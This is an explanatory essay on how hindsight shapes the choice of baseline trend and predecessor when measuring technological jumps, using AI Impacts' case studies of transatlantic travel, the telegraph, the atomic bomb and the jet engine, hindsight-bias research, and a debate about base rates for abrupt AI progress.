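# Hindsight in choosing which past trend a technological jump is measured against

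## How a jump is measured, and where hindsight enters

A technological jump, or discontinuity, is progress that arrives long before it would have if the earlier trend had continued. Its size is usually measured in years, so an invention that achieves in one step what would have taken a century at the old pace is a hundred-year jump. The size therefore depends on both the new technology's recorded performance and the earlier trend the analyst chooses to compare it with. Analysts nearly always choose that trend after they know which technology won.

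People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about how abruptly it will reach human-level ability, so they count past jumps in other technologies to get a base rate. If bridges, ships and explosives have often leapt ahead of trend, a leap in AI needs much less special argument than if they almost never have. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, built a collection of cases for this purpose. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the question matters because advanced AI arriving in a large jump would arguably be more likely to come sooner than predicted, take people by surprise, shift power and be dangerous.

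Atlantic crossings illustrate the terms an analyst needs. The *measure* is the quantity whose progress the analyst tracks, such as the average speed of the fastest crossing. The *predecessor* is the earlier technology whose trend gives the expected value for the new one. The steam liner was the predecessor of the first aircraft to cross without stopping, in 1919. A *lineage* is a series of technologies that the analyst treats as successive steps of one development, in this case sailing ship, steamship and aircraft.

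A *paradigm* is narrower, a family of technologies that share a working principle and a way of improving it. All steamships, for example, push a hull through water, and they got faster mainly through better engines and hulls. The *envelope* is the best performance any technology reached at each date, so the envelope of Atlantic speed follows ships until 1919 and aircraft afterwards. The *crossover* is the date when the new technology overtakes the old on the chosen measure, here 1919. An envelope can look like a single curve and still contain several paradigms. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that argues about AI from the curves of past technologies, treats the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, one after another.

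### The arithmetic

Suppose a measure stood at $m_0$ in year $t_0$, the last data point before the new technology, and at $m_1$ in year $t_1$, when the new technology appeared. Suppose also that it had been improving by a steady amount $r$ each year. The jump in years is then

$$D = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

The size of a jump is the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The old trend would have needed 100 years to add those 200 units, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a measure that stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once shows no jump.

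Many technologies improve by a percentage each year and not by a fixed amount. Equal ratios then take equal times, and logarithms replace the difference:

$$D = \frac{\ln(m_1/m_0)}{g} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth in the logarithm of the measure, which for slow growth is close to the yearly percentage growth. The two formulas can give very different results for the same history. If the measure in the example had taken a hundred years to climb from 400 to 600, the straight line through those points would rise two units a year and give 95 years, while the exponential curve through them would give 66.

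So the analyst has to choose a shape for the trend, which takes some judgement. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. It treats curves that do not bend upward as linear, and leans toward exponential in ambiguous cases. The choice of shape can affect the result more than any feature of the invention does. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. AI Impacts also tried a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a definite date, because it fitted the data on Royal Navy ships, which were used as a proxy for ships in general. On that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead.

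The analyst must also decide where the trend starts. AI Impacts takes the average rate between the first and last points of whatever stretch it judges relevant, rather than fitting a line through all the points. It usually begins a new, faster trend only at the third fast point, so that one jump does not immediately reset expectations. The choice of starting point can greatly change the result, as the Eiffel Tower shows. At 300 metres, it was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, and 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time. Both calculations use the same previous record, the 169-metre Washington Monument of 1884. But the first trend starts in 10,000 BC and rises about 1.4 centimetres a year, while the second starts with a German church spire of 1874 and rises more than two metres a year.

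### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of which were at least a century. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can produce a jump in several trends. For example, Columbus's second voyage was much quicker than his first, and it counts as a 1,465-year jump in the separate trends for the speed of passengers, messages and military payloads. That jump is weak evidence for a theory of progress, because crossing times vary and the earlier trend consisted of a single documented voyage and some guesses about drifting and Viking ships.

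To separate such cases from real surprises, a researcher called a jump robust if they judged that it departed clearly from an established trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of at least a century, including the first two Atlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the atomic bomb. Such jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, and on average they accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

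AI Impacts offers these frequencies only as a loose upper bound, because the researchers went looking for jumps rather than picking trends at random. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then kept the cases for which they could find data. They did exclude some easy finds, such as measures constructed to contain a jump. The AI Impacts methodology page gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street.

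Hindsight affects which inventions people suggest, because they propose ones they know became famous. But fame was an unreliable guide to the size of a jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds of cotton ginned per worker per day, while two obscure earlier gins look like far bigger jumps, unless missing records explain them. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis.

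### Describing the past, or forecasting it over again

A trend can describe how the measure moved through history, using every data point, including those from after the jump. It can also test how well people could have forecast, using only what they knew at the time. The analyst has to decide between these purposes before choosing a trend. A forecast made for a past date using only the information available then is a *simulated prediction*, and a systematic, scored series of them is a hindcast. The researchers on the AI Impacts project disagreed for a while about which of the two purposes they were pursuing, but for most of their measures it made no difference because the trend before the jump was clear either way.

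It makes a large difference for the first non-stop transatlantic flight. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. The previous record was 26.06 knots, set by the liner Mauretania in 1909. When discussing the case, the project's researchers said steamships would have needed some 500 years of linear progress to match the flight's crossing time. The published case study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019), uses speed and puts the jump at 351 years.

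Anyone can use the record speeds to redo the calculation with both a linear and an exponential trend. Both trends run from August 1841, when the fastest liner averaged 10.98 knots, to the Mauretania's record.

| Trend from 1841 to 1909 | Growth | Jump in 1919 | Liner speed it implies for 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.22 knots a year | 351 years | 35.5 knots |
| Exponential | 1.3% a year | about 100 years | about 45 knots |

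In 1952 the liner United States crossed the Atlantic at 35.59 knots, almost exactly on the straight line. So steamship progress was linear, and the larger figure is right as a description of what happened.

Nobody in 1919 had that data point. The records available then were ambiguous but, if anything, favoured the exponential. At the end of 1876, about halfway along, the record was just under 16 knots, compared with 17 on the exponential curve and nearly 19 on the straight line. An analyst who used only those records and followed AI Impacts' rule of leaning toward exponential in unclear cases could have defended a jump of about a century. Knowing what liners did over the next thirty years more than triples that figure.

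Even a century probably overstates the surprise for someone who was following aviation. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could already fly at about the speed the Mauretania would reach six years later. Limited range kept them out of the Atlantic record. Once an aircraft could fly some 1,600 miles nonstop, it was bound to cross at the speed aircraft had reached by then, and in 1919 several crews were preparing to attempt the crossing for a newspaper's cash prize. A simulated prediction therefore depends on whom the analyst imagines making it, since an aircraft engineer would have been much less surprised than a shipping clerk with a table of liner speeds.

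The Atlantic telegraph raises the same difficulty more sharply. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic, and finds a jump of 2,085 years with the first cable in 1858 and one of 1,335 years with the second in 1866. The first cable barely worked. It took more than sixteen hours to transmit a message from Queen Victoria and failed altogether after six weeks. The second performed about as well as a good telegraph cable of its day.

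On the graph, that makes the second cable nearly as big a jump as the change from ships to cables. An informed person in the early 1860s would hardly have seen it that way. Telegraphs worked well on land, and the open questions were how long it would take to get an ordinary cable working under the ocean and when someone would pay for the next expedition. That person would have learned very little by extending a line through past message speeds.

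The 1,335-year figure includes the first cable in the past trend. The expected rate is therefore the average increase in speed from a steamship in 1841 to a faulty cable in 1858, about 26 knots a year. If the trend included only ships, which had been gaining about a fifth of a knot a year, the second cable would be more than 160,000 years early.

Another problem with simulated prediction is that facts now collected in one spreadsheet were once scattered or secret. Builders in different parts of the world set records for bridges and tall buildings that others may not have heard of, and in 1945 probably nobody knew the state of both the American and the German atomic bomb projects. So a trend that looks smooth in the assembled data may have been invisible to everyone at the time.

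The project's researchers granted that simulated predictions would correct misleading results like the second cable's, and that forecasting was the point of the work. They still put description first, for four reasons. Other people can reuse a description for other purposes, such as finding how large a typical major advance is. It spares the analyst from modeling a hypothetical forecaster, which is complicated and leaves much room for subjective error. It makes technologies easier to compare, since a good simulated prediction requires inside knowledge of each field. And it is easier to build a simulated prediction from a description than the reverse.

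The worry about relying on a hypothetical forecaster is reasonable, but describing the past trend still involves one, because AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above "what one would have expected by extrapolation". Its written procedure mostly follows this definition, reassessing the best guess at the trend for each data point from the trend so far. Using the liners of the 1930s and 1950s to decide the shape of the curve for 1919 departs from that procedure. The departure does little harm when measuring how far a technology can move in one step, but it matters more when estimating how often a sensible forecaster would be surprised, which is closer to what people ask about AI.

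### Whether people can set the outcome aside

A simulated prediction requires the analyst to ignore what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran three experiments to test whether people can do this, and reported them in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975; reprinted 2003).

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group was told nothing about the result. Each of four other groups read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred, and for three of those groups the statement was false. Fischhoff ran this six times with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons between people who had been told an outcome and people who had not.

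In all 24, hearing that an outcome had happened raised the probability people gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. English-speaking students who had not heard the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who heard that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those who had heard no result gave it 4.28.

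Fischhoff pointed out that none of this is necessarily a mistake. Nobody can say what the correct probability of a single war's outcome was, and people can learn from a result. A judge who has seen four similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, can reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing that they won another.

The other two experiments are harder to explain as learning, because students were asked to ignore the outcome. Fischhoff told 80 students what had happened and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than people who had not known, an effect nearly as large as the original. Another 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere had answered without being told the outcome, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. People seem to have been either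 unaware of the outcome's influence or unable to undo it.

Hindsight bias is probably real, but its strength in the task in Fischhoff's second experiment is unsettled. Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight bias* (2012), count more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias, in fields that include medical diagnosis, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. Direct repetitions of Fischhoff's experiment have had more mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), found the effect again with 890 participants, and the record of replications in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* gives its average size as a substantial 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave 0.12. FORRT lists a second failure,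 from 2024, but its topic and reported result match the Brazilian study so closely that the two may be the same experiment.

Fischhoff's students judged wars and therapy cases from a one-paragraph description, without fitting a curve. An analyst with dated records and a formula is less exposed to hindsight, because once the values and the rate are set, knowing the outcome cannot change $D$. Hindsight can still affect the analyst's earlier choices of measure, starting year, curve shape and predecessor.

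The experiments also don't establish which way an analyst would err. If hindsight makes outcomes look more likely than they were, people should tend to choose trends that lead smoothly up to the winning technology, which would make the measured jumps too small. Fischhoff, in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". AI forecasters would then use a base rate of jumps that is too low. But using the later steamship records made the 1919 jump bigger, and starting a search from famous leaps raises the number of jumps found. Both effects come from using later information, and they can occur even when an analyst judges probabilities soundly.

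The relevance ratings bear most directly on the choice of a trend, because deciding which earlier technologies count as predecessors of a later one means judging which facts matter. The remark about the officers' caution stood out to students who believed that the British had won. Similarly, an early device may look like an obvious forerunner mainly to people who know what it led to.

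## Choosing the predecessor: the atomic bomb and the jet engine

Most people would probably give the atomic bomb as their first example of a technological leap. It looks like a leap because it far outdid chemical explosives, which did the same job using different physics. But an analyst who compares it with earlier nuclear materials can conclude that it was no leap at all.

### The seven-thousand-year figure

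AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* scores each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT one kilogram of it can replace, using figures from Wikipedia. In a December 2020 copy of Wikipedia's *TNT equivalent* article, black powder, the traditional form of gunpowder, scores 0.55. TNT scores 1 by definition, and hexanitrobenzene, the strongest pre-1945 chemical explosive in the data, scores 1.85. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, scores 4,500.

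AI Impacts dates gunpowder to about 800 and hexanitrobenzene to 1942, and treats progress as exponential. Before 1945, then, the yearly growth was

$$g = \frac{\ln(1.85/0.55)}{1942-800} \approx 0.001062$$

or about a tenth of one per cent. Fat Man came three years after hexanitrobenzene and was some 2,400 times as powerful for its weight, so the jump is

$$D = \frac{\ln(4500/1.85)}{0.001062} - 3 \approx 7{,}300 \text{ years}$$

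AI Impacts puts the jump at around seven thousand years. It also tried a linear trend and an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, and says that both give more than three thousand years. The Wikipedia scores allow a rough reconstruction if the trend without gunpowder starts with nitroglycerin in 1847.

| Trend before 1945 | Growth | Jump in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene | 0.11% a year | about 7,300 years |
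| Exponential, nitroglycerin to hexanitrobenzene | 0.19% a year | about 4,000 years |
| Straight line, gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene | 0.0011 points a year | about 4 million years |

The straight line is a poor way to describe a 2,400-fold change, and it exaggerates the bomb's jump. But the jump is still large when measured against any reasonable curve through the chemical explosives.

The exact number is much less reliable. Wikipedia warns that an explosive has no single true score, because the score depends on the task, and offers its table only as an example. If gunpowder scored 0.4, the jump would be about 5,800 years, and if it scored 0.8, about 10,600. AI Impacts also compares the weight of a whole nuclear bomb with the weight of chemical explosive alone, which it says modestly understates the change. The understatement looks more than modest if only the plutonium is weighed. Fat Man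 contained 6.2 kilograms of it, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, and dividing the bomb's 20 kilotons by that weight gives 3.2 million times TNT and a jump of about 13,500 years. Still, there is a good case for weighing the whole bomb, because the plutonium would not have exploded without the conventional explosives that compressed it.

Hexanitrobenzene is an odd choice for the last point of the old trend. German chemists proposed a way to make it during the war, so hardly anyone outside Germany could have plotted it in 1945. It is also so sensitive to light that no explosive in production uses it. The choice makes little difference here, because ending the trend at PETN, which scores 1.66, gives about 7,800 years. PETN is a military explosive that chemists had known since the 1890s.

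The jump also depends on measuring explosive energy per unit of weight rather than per dollar. AI Impacts roughly estimates that the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $17,000 from an early atomic bomb, excluding development costs, and about $10,000 from TNT itself.

### Function and mechanism

These calculations all compare the bomb *by function*, with the chemical explosives that did the same job before it. A comparison *by mechanism* would use whatever earlier technology worked on the same principle. A comparison by function would measure the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic against steamships, while a comparison by mechanism would measure it against earlier aircraft.

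The atomic bomb's earliest predecessor by mechanism is radium. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a gram of radium continuously gives off about 100 calories of heat an hour with no visible change. A gram of TNT releases 1,000 calories, so radium gives off as much energy as its own weight of TNT every ten hours. In a little over five years, it gives off as much energy per gram as the Fat Man bomb did.

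Radium keeps releasing energy for centuries. Its half-life is 1,600 years, so an average atom lasts about 2,300 years, or 20 million hours. At the 1903 rate, a gram releases about two billion calories in all. Weight for weight, that is two million times as much energy as TNT and about 450 times as much as the whole Fat Man bomb. Modern figures, which include the decay of everything radium turns into, put the total at three to four million times TNT, close to what the plutonium in Fat Man yielded for its weight.

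With radium in the trend, the best value before the bomb is higher than the bomb's own. The jump in 1945 disappears.

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy that various materials hold per kilogram, and the figures are a reason not to count materials that cannot explode as predecessors of the atomic bomb. Animal fat holds 37 megajoules, petrol 44 and TNT only 4.6, so if slow release counted, fat and petrol would both rank above TNT. TNT is useful because it releases its energy quickly. At its detonation velocity of 6,900 metres a second, a one-kilogram ball of it goes off in less than ten millionths of a second, whereas a kilogram of radium gives off heat only about as fast as an incandescent light bulb.

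Including materials that release energy slowly also moves the jump but doesn't remove it. The best chemical fuel on Grace's list, hydrogen, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram. The weakest nuclear source, the slow decay of tritium, holds 583,529. Nothing on the list lies between them. On a graph of stored energy, the jump comes with radium around 1900, and the bomb falls well below a record that a few grams of laboratory material had set decades earlier. The graph is a reasonable history of what physicists knew about energy, but it is useless as a history of explosives because it doesn't show the event that changed warfare.

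"The same principle" is also ambiguous. If the principle is energy from the atomic nucleus, the predecessor is radium. If it is a chain reaction, the predecessor is TNT again, because the older explosives were chain reactions too, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Grace attributes the jump to the huge difference in scale between chemical and nuclear energy, with no alternatives in between.

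A third way to describe the bomb is as a chain reaction of splitting nuclei, which leaves the nuclear reactor as its only kind of predecessor. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. It was a stack of graphite and uranium that weighed hundreds of tons and produced about half a watt on its first run. It released far less energy per kilogram than gunpowder, so by that measure the bomb was a far bigger jump from the reactor than from TNT. But the reactor was already far ahead of the bomb if measured by the energy stored in its uranium.

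So comparing technologies by mechanism does not reliably make a jump look smaller. It gives the analyst several predecessors to choose from, and the analyst already knows which of the bomb's properties turned out to matter.

### What an informed observer could have named

Asking which predecessor someone could have named at the time is one check on hindsight. For the atomic bomb, the answer changes quickly, and after 1940 it depends on whether that person was allowed to know about the research.

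| Date | By function | By mechanism | What anyone could say about a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Nitroglycerin and similar compounds | Radium, whose decay nobody could speed up | Vast energy exists, with no known way to release it |
| November 1938 | The same, with newer compounds such as RDX | Radium, and atoms changed one at a time in laboratories | Leo Szilard had a secret patent on a chain reaction but no element that would sustain one |
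| March 1940 | The same | Splitting uranium nuclei, seen only in laboratories | A secret calculation: thousands of tons of dynamite from five kilograms of uranium |
| July 1945 | Wartime mixtures based on RDX | Secret reactors, the first from December 1942 | Bets at Los Alamos ran from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT |

In 1910 a well-read person could have known roughly how much energy atoms held. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had estimated in 1903 that radioactive change releases at least twenty thousand times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. The following year Soddy told British military engineers that whoever learned to control this energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth.

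H. G. Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on Soddy's popular book about radium. In the novel, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" that burn for weeks, fuelled by an invented element that loses half its strength every seventeen days. Wells had imagined a faster version of radioactive decay, the only nuclear process then known, so he correctly predicted where the bomb's energy would come from but not that it would be released in an instant.

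Wells looks like a remarkable forecaster today, but a reader in 1914 had no particular reason to take his atomic bombs more seriously than the Martians of *The War of the Worlds*.

Twenty more years of physics did not make the forecast easier. In 1933 Rutherford, who had helped to estimate the energy, dismissed the idea of getting power from transforming atoms as "moonshine". The report annoyed Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, and he soon thought of a chain reaction, which would multiply if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He did not know which element would do this. In November 1938, an informed observer who ignored nuclear bombs would have agreed with eminent physicists.

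Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the missing process a month later, when they showed that uranium struck by neutrons yields barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Grace dates the general belief among physicists that a bomb was plausible to about 1939. By March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had calculated for the British government that five kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 would explode like several thousand tons of dynamite, roughly a million times the uranium's weight. The ratio for Fat Man's plutonium was 3.2 million, so their calculation came within a small multiple of the result five years ahead, with no earlier device to extrapolate from.

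Assuming that the technology grew steadily from the discovery of fission to the first test seven years later makes little difference, Grace finds. Progress in each of those years would still have equaled about a thousand years of the old trend.

By July 1945 the people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, were arguing only about how well it would work. In a betting pool on the first test, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose 300 tons of TNT and Edward Teller chose 45,000. The actual yield was around 20,000 tons. Someone who had read the calculations would have considered that a good result and not very surprising. But even Oppenheimer's low guess implied an explosive yield about 65 times that of TNT weighing as much as the whole bomb, which is more than 3,300 years ahead of the explosives trend. Outside the project, anyone who had followed the published work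 on fission in 1939 could suspect that a bomb was possible, but few could know how close it was.

### Was the line worth drawing?

Richard Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, published some patterns he had noticed in the history of inventions, and a reader objected to the whole approach in the comments. The reader argued that nobody before 1945 would have thought of plotting explosive power per kilogram over eleven centuries. The important fact about the bomb was that nuclear energy is about a million times denser than chemical energy. Physics determines that ratio, so anyone who wanted to know it should have looked at measurements of atomic masses. The reader also argued that, with enough freedom to choose the technology, the measure and the years, anyone can find a smooth curve or a jump, so a law of smooth progress explains nothing.

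Much of this is right. The chemical trend was of no use to Frisch and Peierls. It predicts a score of about 1.86 for 1945 and gives no indication that the next explosive might score in the thousands.

The objection also involves some hindsight. The reader suggested comparing the masses of uranium and its fission products early in the twentieth century, but nobody knew that uranium had fission products until December 1938. From mass measurements in the 1920s, a physicist could work out that rearranging nuclei would release enormous energy, which was already clear from radium, but not whether there was a way to trigger the release or when somebody would find one. Rutherford knew the energies better than almost anyone and still got the practical question wrong. Physicists could estimate very well how powerful a nuclear bomb would be, but until 1939 they had little basis for judging whether one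 could be built.

Korzekwa replied to the reader that new technologies usually, though not always, start out too poor to be of much use. He thought the bomb was an exception because its material was so scarce and costly that building a useless test version first would have made no sense. The Hiroshima bomb alone used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium. In his view, lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources as nuclear explosives had over chemical ones, and the first laser was about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb. But the first laser was not much use, because trying again was cheap and nobody needed the first one to work well.

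Grace gives a more physical explanation. A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material, without which the chain reaction dies out, so bombs only slightly better than TNT "were basically out". A reader of that essay rightly pointed out that some real weapons had tiny yields, such as the American Davy Crockett of the early 1960s. Frisch and Peierls had also calculated that a one-kilogram bomb would be some 500 times weaker than a five-kilogram one. But the measure here is power for weight, and the Davy Crockett's warhead still scores 1,000 on Wikipedia's table. If the first nuclear weapon had had that score, the jump would have been about 5,900 years.

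Both explanations were devised after the event, but both could be true. An analyst can still use them in advance by asking whether a weak early version is possible and whether anyone would bother to build it.

### Does new physics cancel the base rate?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued over the same example in September 2021, during a longer online debate about whether AI would advance gradually. Bensinger imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that totally new physics would one day allow bombs able to level cities. He asked how likely they should have thought it was that the first such bomb would also ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth.

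Bensinger thought the history of other inventions was almost worthless here. Once people know the bomb works in a completely different way from gunpowder, its power is a question about physics, and records of ships and buildings add practically nothing.

Shah preferred to start from the historical record. If one technology in twenty had turned out to have some drastic effect of this kind, 5% would be a sensible starting estimate, which more detailed knowledge could change. Shah compared this to hearing that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. It is reasonable to think this unlikely just because most people don't have one, and then to change one's mind on learning that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah agreed that "totally new physics", a detail of that sort, should shift the estimate a good deal and make comparisons with other technologies harder to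 use, but would not discard those comparisons completely.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the debate, thought one could still learn something about people from history, for example that great leaps of insight are rare and that people tend to overrate new technologies. Bensinger answered that no one can work out how big a nuclear explosion is from either fact.

Bensinger has the stronger argument about the bomb. When Teller worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, Hans Bethe addressed the question by calculation, and a table of past inventions probably could not have helped. But the alien tells the person in 1800 that the new physics exists and will produce a city-destroying weapon, which puts that person roughly where Frisch and Peierls stood in 1940. Rutherford had no such information in 1933. For a forecaster who does not yet know whether any such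 mechanism is coming, the frequency of past surprises may be the only evidence.

Shah eventually accepted Bensinger's points about the bomb and said they really disagreed about whether human-level AI would involve anything like totally new physics. Shah guessed that it would not, seeing no reason to think the human brain was different in kind from existing neural networks. Bensinger was reasoning from a known case, human beings, much as someone might have reasoned about a bomb from the processes that power the Sun, and did not claim that AI needed mysterious new principles. In effect, they had picked different predecessors for future AI, with Shah comparing it to earlier AI and Bensinger to the human mind, which had already transformed the world once.

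### The jet engine

The jet engine also replaced one physical mechanism with another, yet the speed records show almost no jump when it arrived. By function, its predecessor was the piston engine driving a propeller, and the obvious measure is the speed of the fastest aircraft. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in March 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 miles an hour. Jets had by then held the record for more than a decade.

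The first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew in August 1939. It was slower than the propeller aircraft that had set the speed record of 469 miles an hour that April. The first official jet record came in November 1945, when a Gloster Meteor reached 606 miles an hour. Official records had been rising by nearly 14 miles an hour a year since 1906, so the Meteor was only three or four years ahead of that trend.

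AI Impacts counts only official records, and the war stopped anyone from setting them for six years. In October 1941 a German rocket aircraft, the Me 163, secretly reached 624 miles an hour. If that flight were included, there would be a jump of about nine years of progress in 1941, still under the threshold, and the Meteor would have no record.

A simulated prediction would have done very well here. Someone who knew nothing about jets and drew a straight line through the official speed records up to the spring of 1928 would have predicted about 560 miles an hour for November 1945. The Meteor flew 8% faster than that.

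Grace noticed something similar with cars. The first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined cars were not much faster, but their speeds then climbed more steeply. She suggests that people may introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, without waiting until it works well. Even a weak jet engine can propel an aircraft, so engineers could build one, measure it and improve it. An atomic bomb, by contrast, cannot explode without a critical mass of fissile material.

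The 1956 jump came from supersonic flight rather than a new kind of engine, and its size depends on which earlier aircraft it is compared with. AI Impacts uses all earlier aircraft records, which had risen by 16 miles an hour a year. By that measure, the Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years ahead. Jet records alone had risen by about 22 miles an hour a year since 1945, which puts it 13 to 14 years ahead. Both figures pass AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, but the second only narrowly.

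The jet engine's mechanism descends from earlier turbines. *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* traces that line from early paddle wheels to modern turbojets and treats the turbojet as one of its radical innovations. The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), follows a similar path through water turbines, steam turbines and the turbine-driven superchargers that fed compressed air to piston engines. Aircraft speed is not a meaningful measure for most of these machines. An analyst who chose this lineage would have to track something like efficiency or power-to-weight ratio instead, which would answer a different question.

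Constant also explains why anyone wanted a jet while propeller aircraft were still breaking records every few years. He attributes it to a *presumptive anomaly*, in which the existing technology has not failed, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something else would do much better. In the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied that well-shaped aircraft could approach the speed of sound, where propellers would lose efficiency, and that turbines could become far more efficient.

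Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, reasoned in this way about flying at 500 miles an hour in the thin air of the stratosphere. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain*, he concluded that it would take a rocket or a gas turbine, and by about 1929 he had settled on a turbine without a piston engine or propeller. The 1928 trend line reaches 500 miles an hour in 1941, a date Whittle's theory could not have supplied, but nobody could have learned from the line that propellers would have to go.

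Familiarity with earlier turbines did not necessarily help people foresee the jet engine. An engineer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* recalled that Adolph Meyer, chief engineer of the Swiss turbine maker Brown-Boveri, did not believe a gas turbine could ever be light enough to fly. His doubt was reasonable for someone used to stationary power-station turbines. The magazine dates Hans von Ohain's run of a demonstration engine in Germany to March 1937. Four people had built the engine in eleven months, and it produced 550 pounds of thrust.

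The companies that made jet engines don't fit neatly into the turbine lineage either. Nearly all steam-turbine firms failed at making them. Rolls-Royce, which had made its name in aviation with piston engines, invested heavily in the turbojet and became one of the most important jet engine manufacturers.

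## Choosing between one technology's curve and the best available

The official airspeed records put piston aircraft and jets into one series, so an analyst who uses them never has to pick a single predecessor. That series is an envelope. If $p_i(t)$ is the performance of technology $i$ at time $t$, the envelope is

$$E(t) = \max_i p_i(t)$$

An analyst can compare a new technology with its own earlier performance or with the envelope, which is the best performance available from any technology at each date. The two comparisons often give very different jumps, and much of the difference depends on how early people began recording the new technology's performance.

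The envelope of best available performance cannot jump if every technology improves gradually and its record goes back to its poor beginnings. A new technology that starts far below the old one leaves the envelope unchanged until it catches up. The two are then equal, so the envelope passes from one curve to the other without a gap, and only its slope changes. But if the new technology's first recorded value is already above the old one's, the envelope jumps to that value.

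### A bend that can look like a jump

Suppose an old technology stands at 100 and grows 2% a year, while a new one stands at 10 and grows 20%, both at continuous rates. They cross when $100e^{0.02t} = 10e^{0.20t}$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{0.18} \approx 12.8 \text{ years}$$

Someone who checks both technologies every year first finds the new one ahead in year 13, at 134.6. Its own curve predicted exactly that, so by that comparison the jump is zero. The last value on the envelope was the old technology's 127.1 in year 12, and the envelope had been growing by 2% a year, so by the other comparison the jump is

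$$D = \frac{\ln(134.6/127.1)}{0.02} - 1 \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

Now suppose the record keepers don't hear of the new technology until year 20. By then it has reached 546, and the old one only 149. At 2% a year, the old technology would need another 65 years to reach 546.

| When the new technology enters the record | Jump from its own curve | Jump from the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with yearly readings | 0 | about 2 years |
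| In year 20 | 0, if someone recovers the early data | about 65 years |

The two technologies behave identically in both rows.

How often people take readings also affects whether a jump passes the threshold. In year 14 the new technology gains another 20% where the old trend predicted 2%, which is ten years of progress in one year, or a nine-year jump. The same jump recurs every year until the analyst accepts that the trend has changed. All of these jumps fall just short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. With readings every two years, the first record would be nearly 11 years ahead and the next one 18, and both would pass it.

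Early data points for a technology can be missing for ordinary reasons. A list of records omits a new technology until it beats the incumbent. Governments keep some new technologies secret, as Germany did with the Me 163. People who chart the history of a whole field often give each technology a single point, usually from a time when it already worked well.

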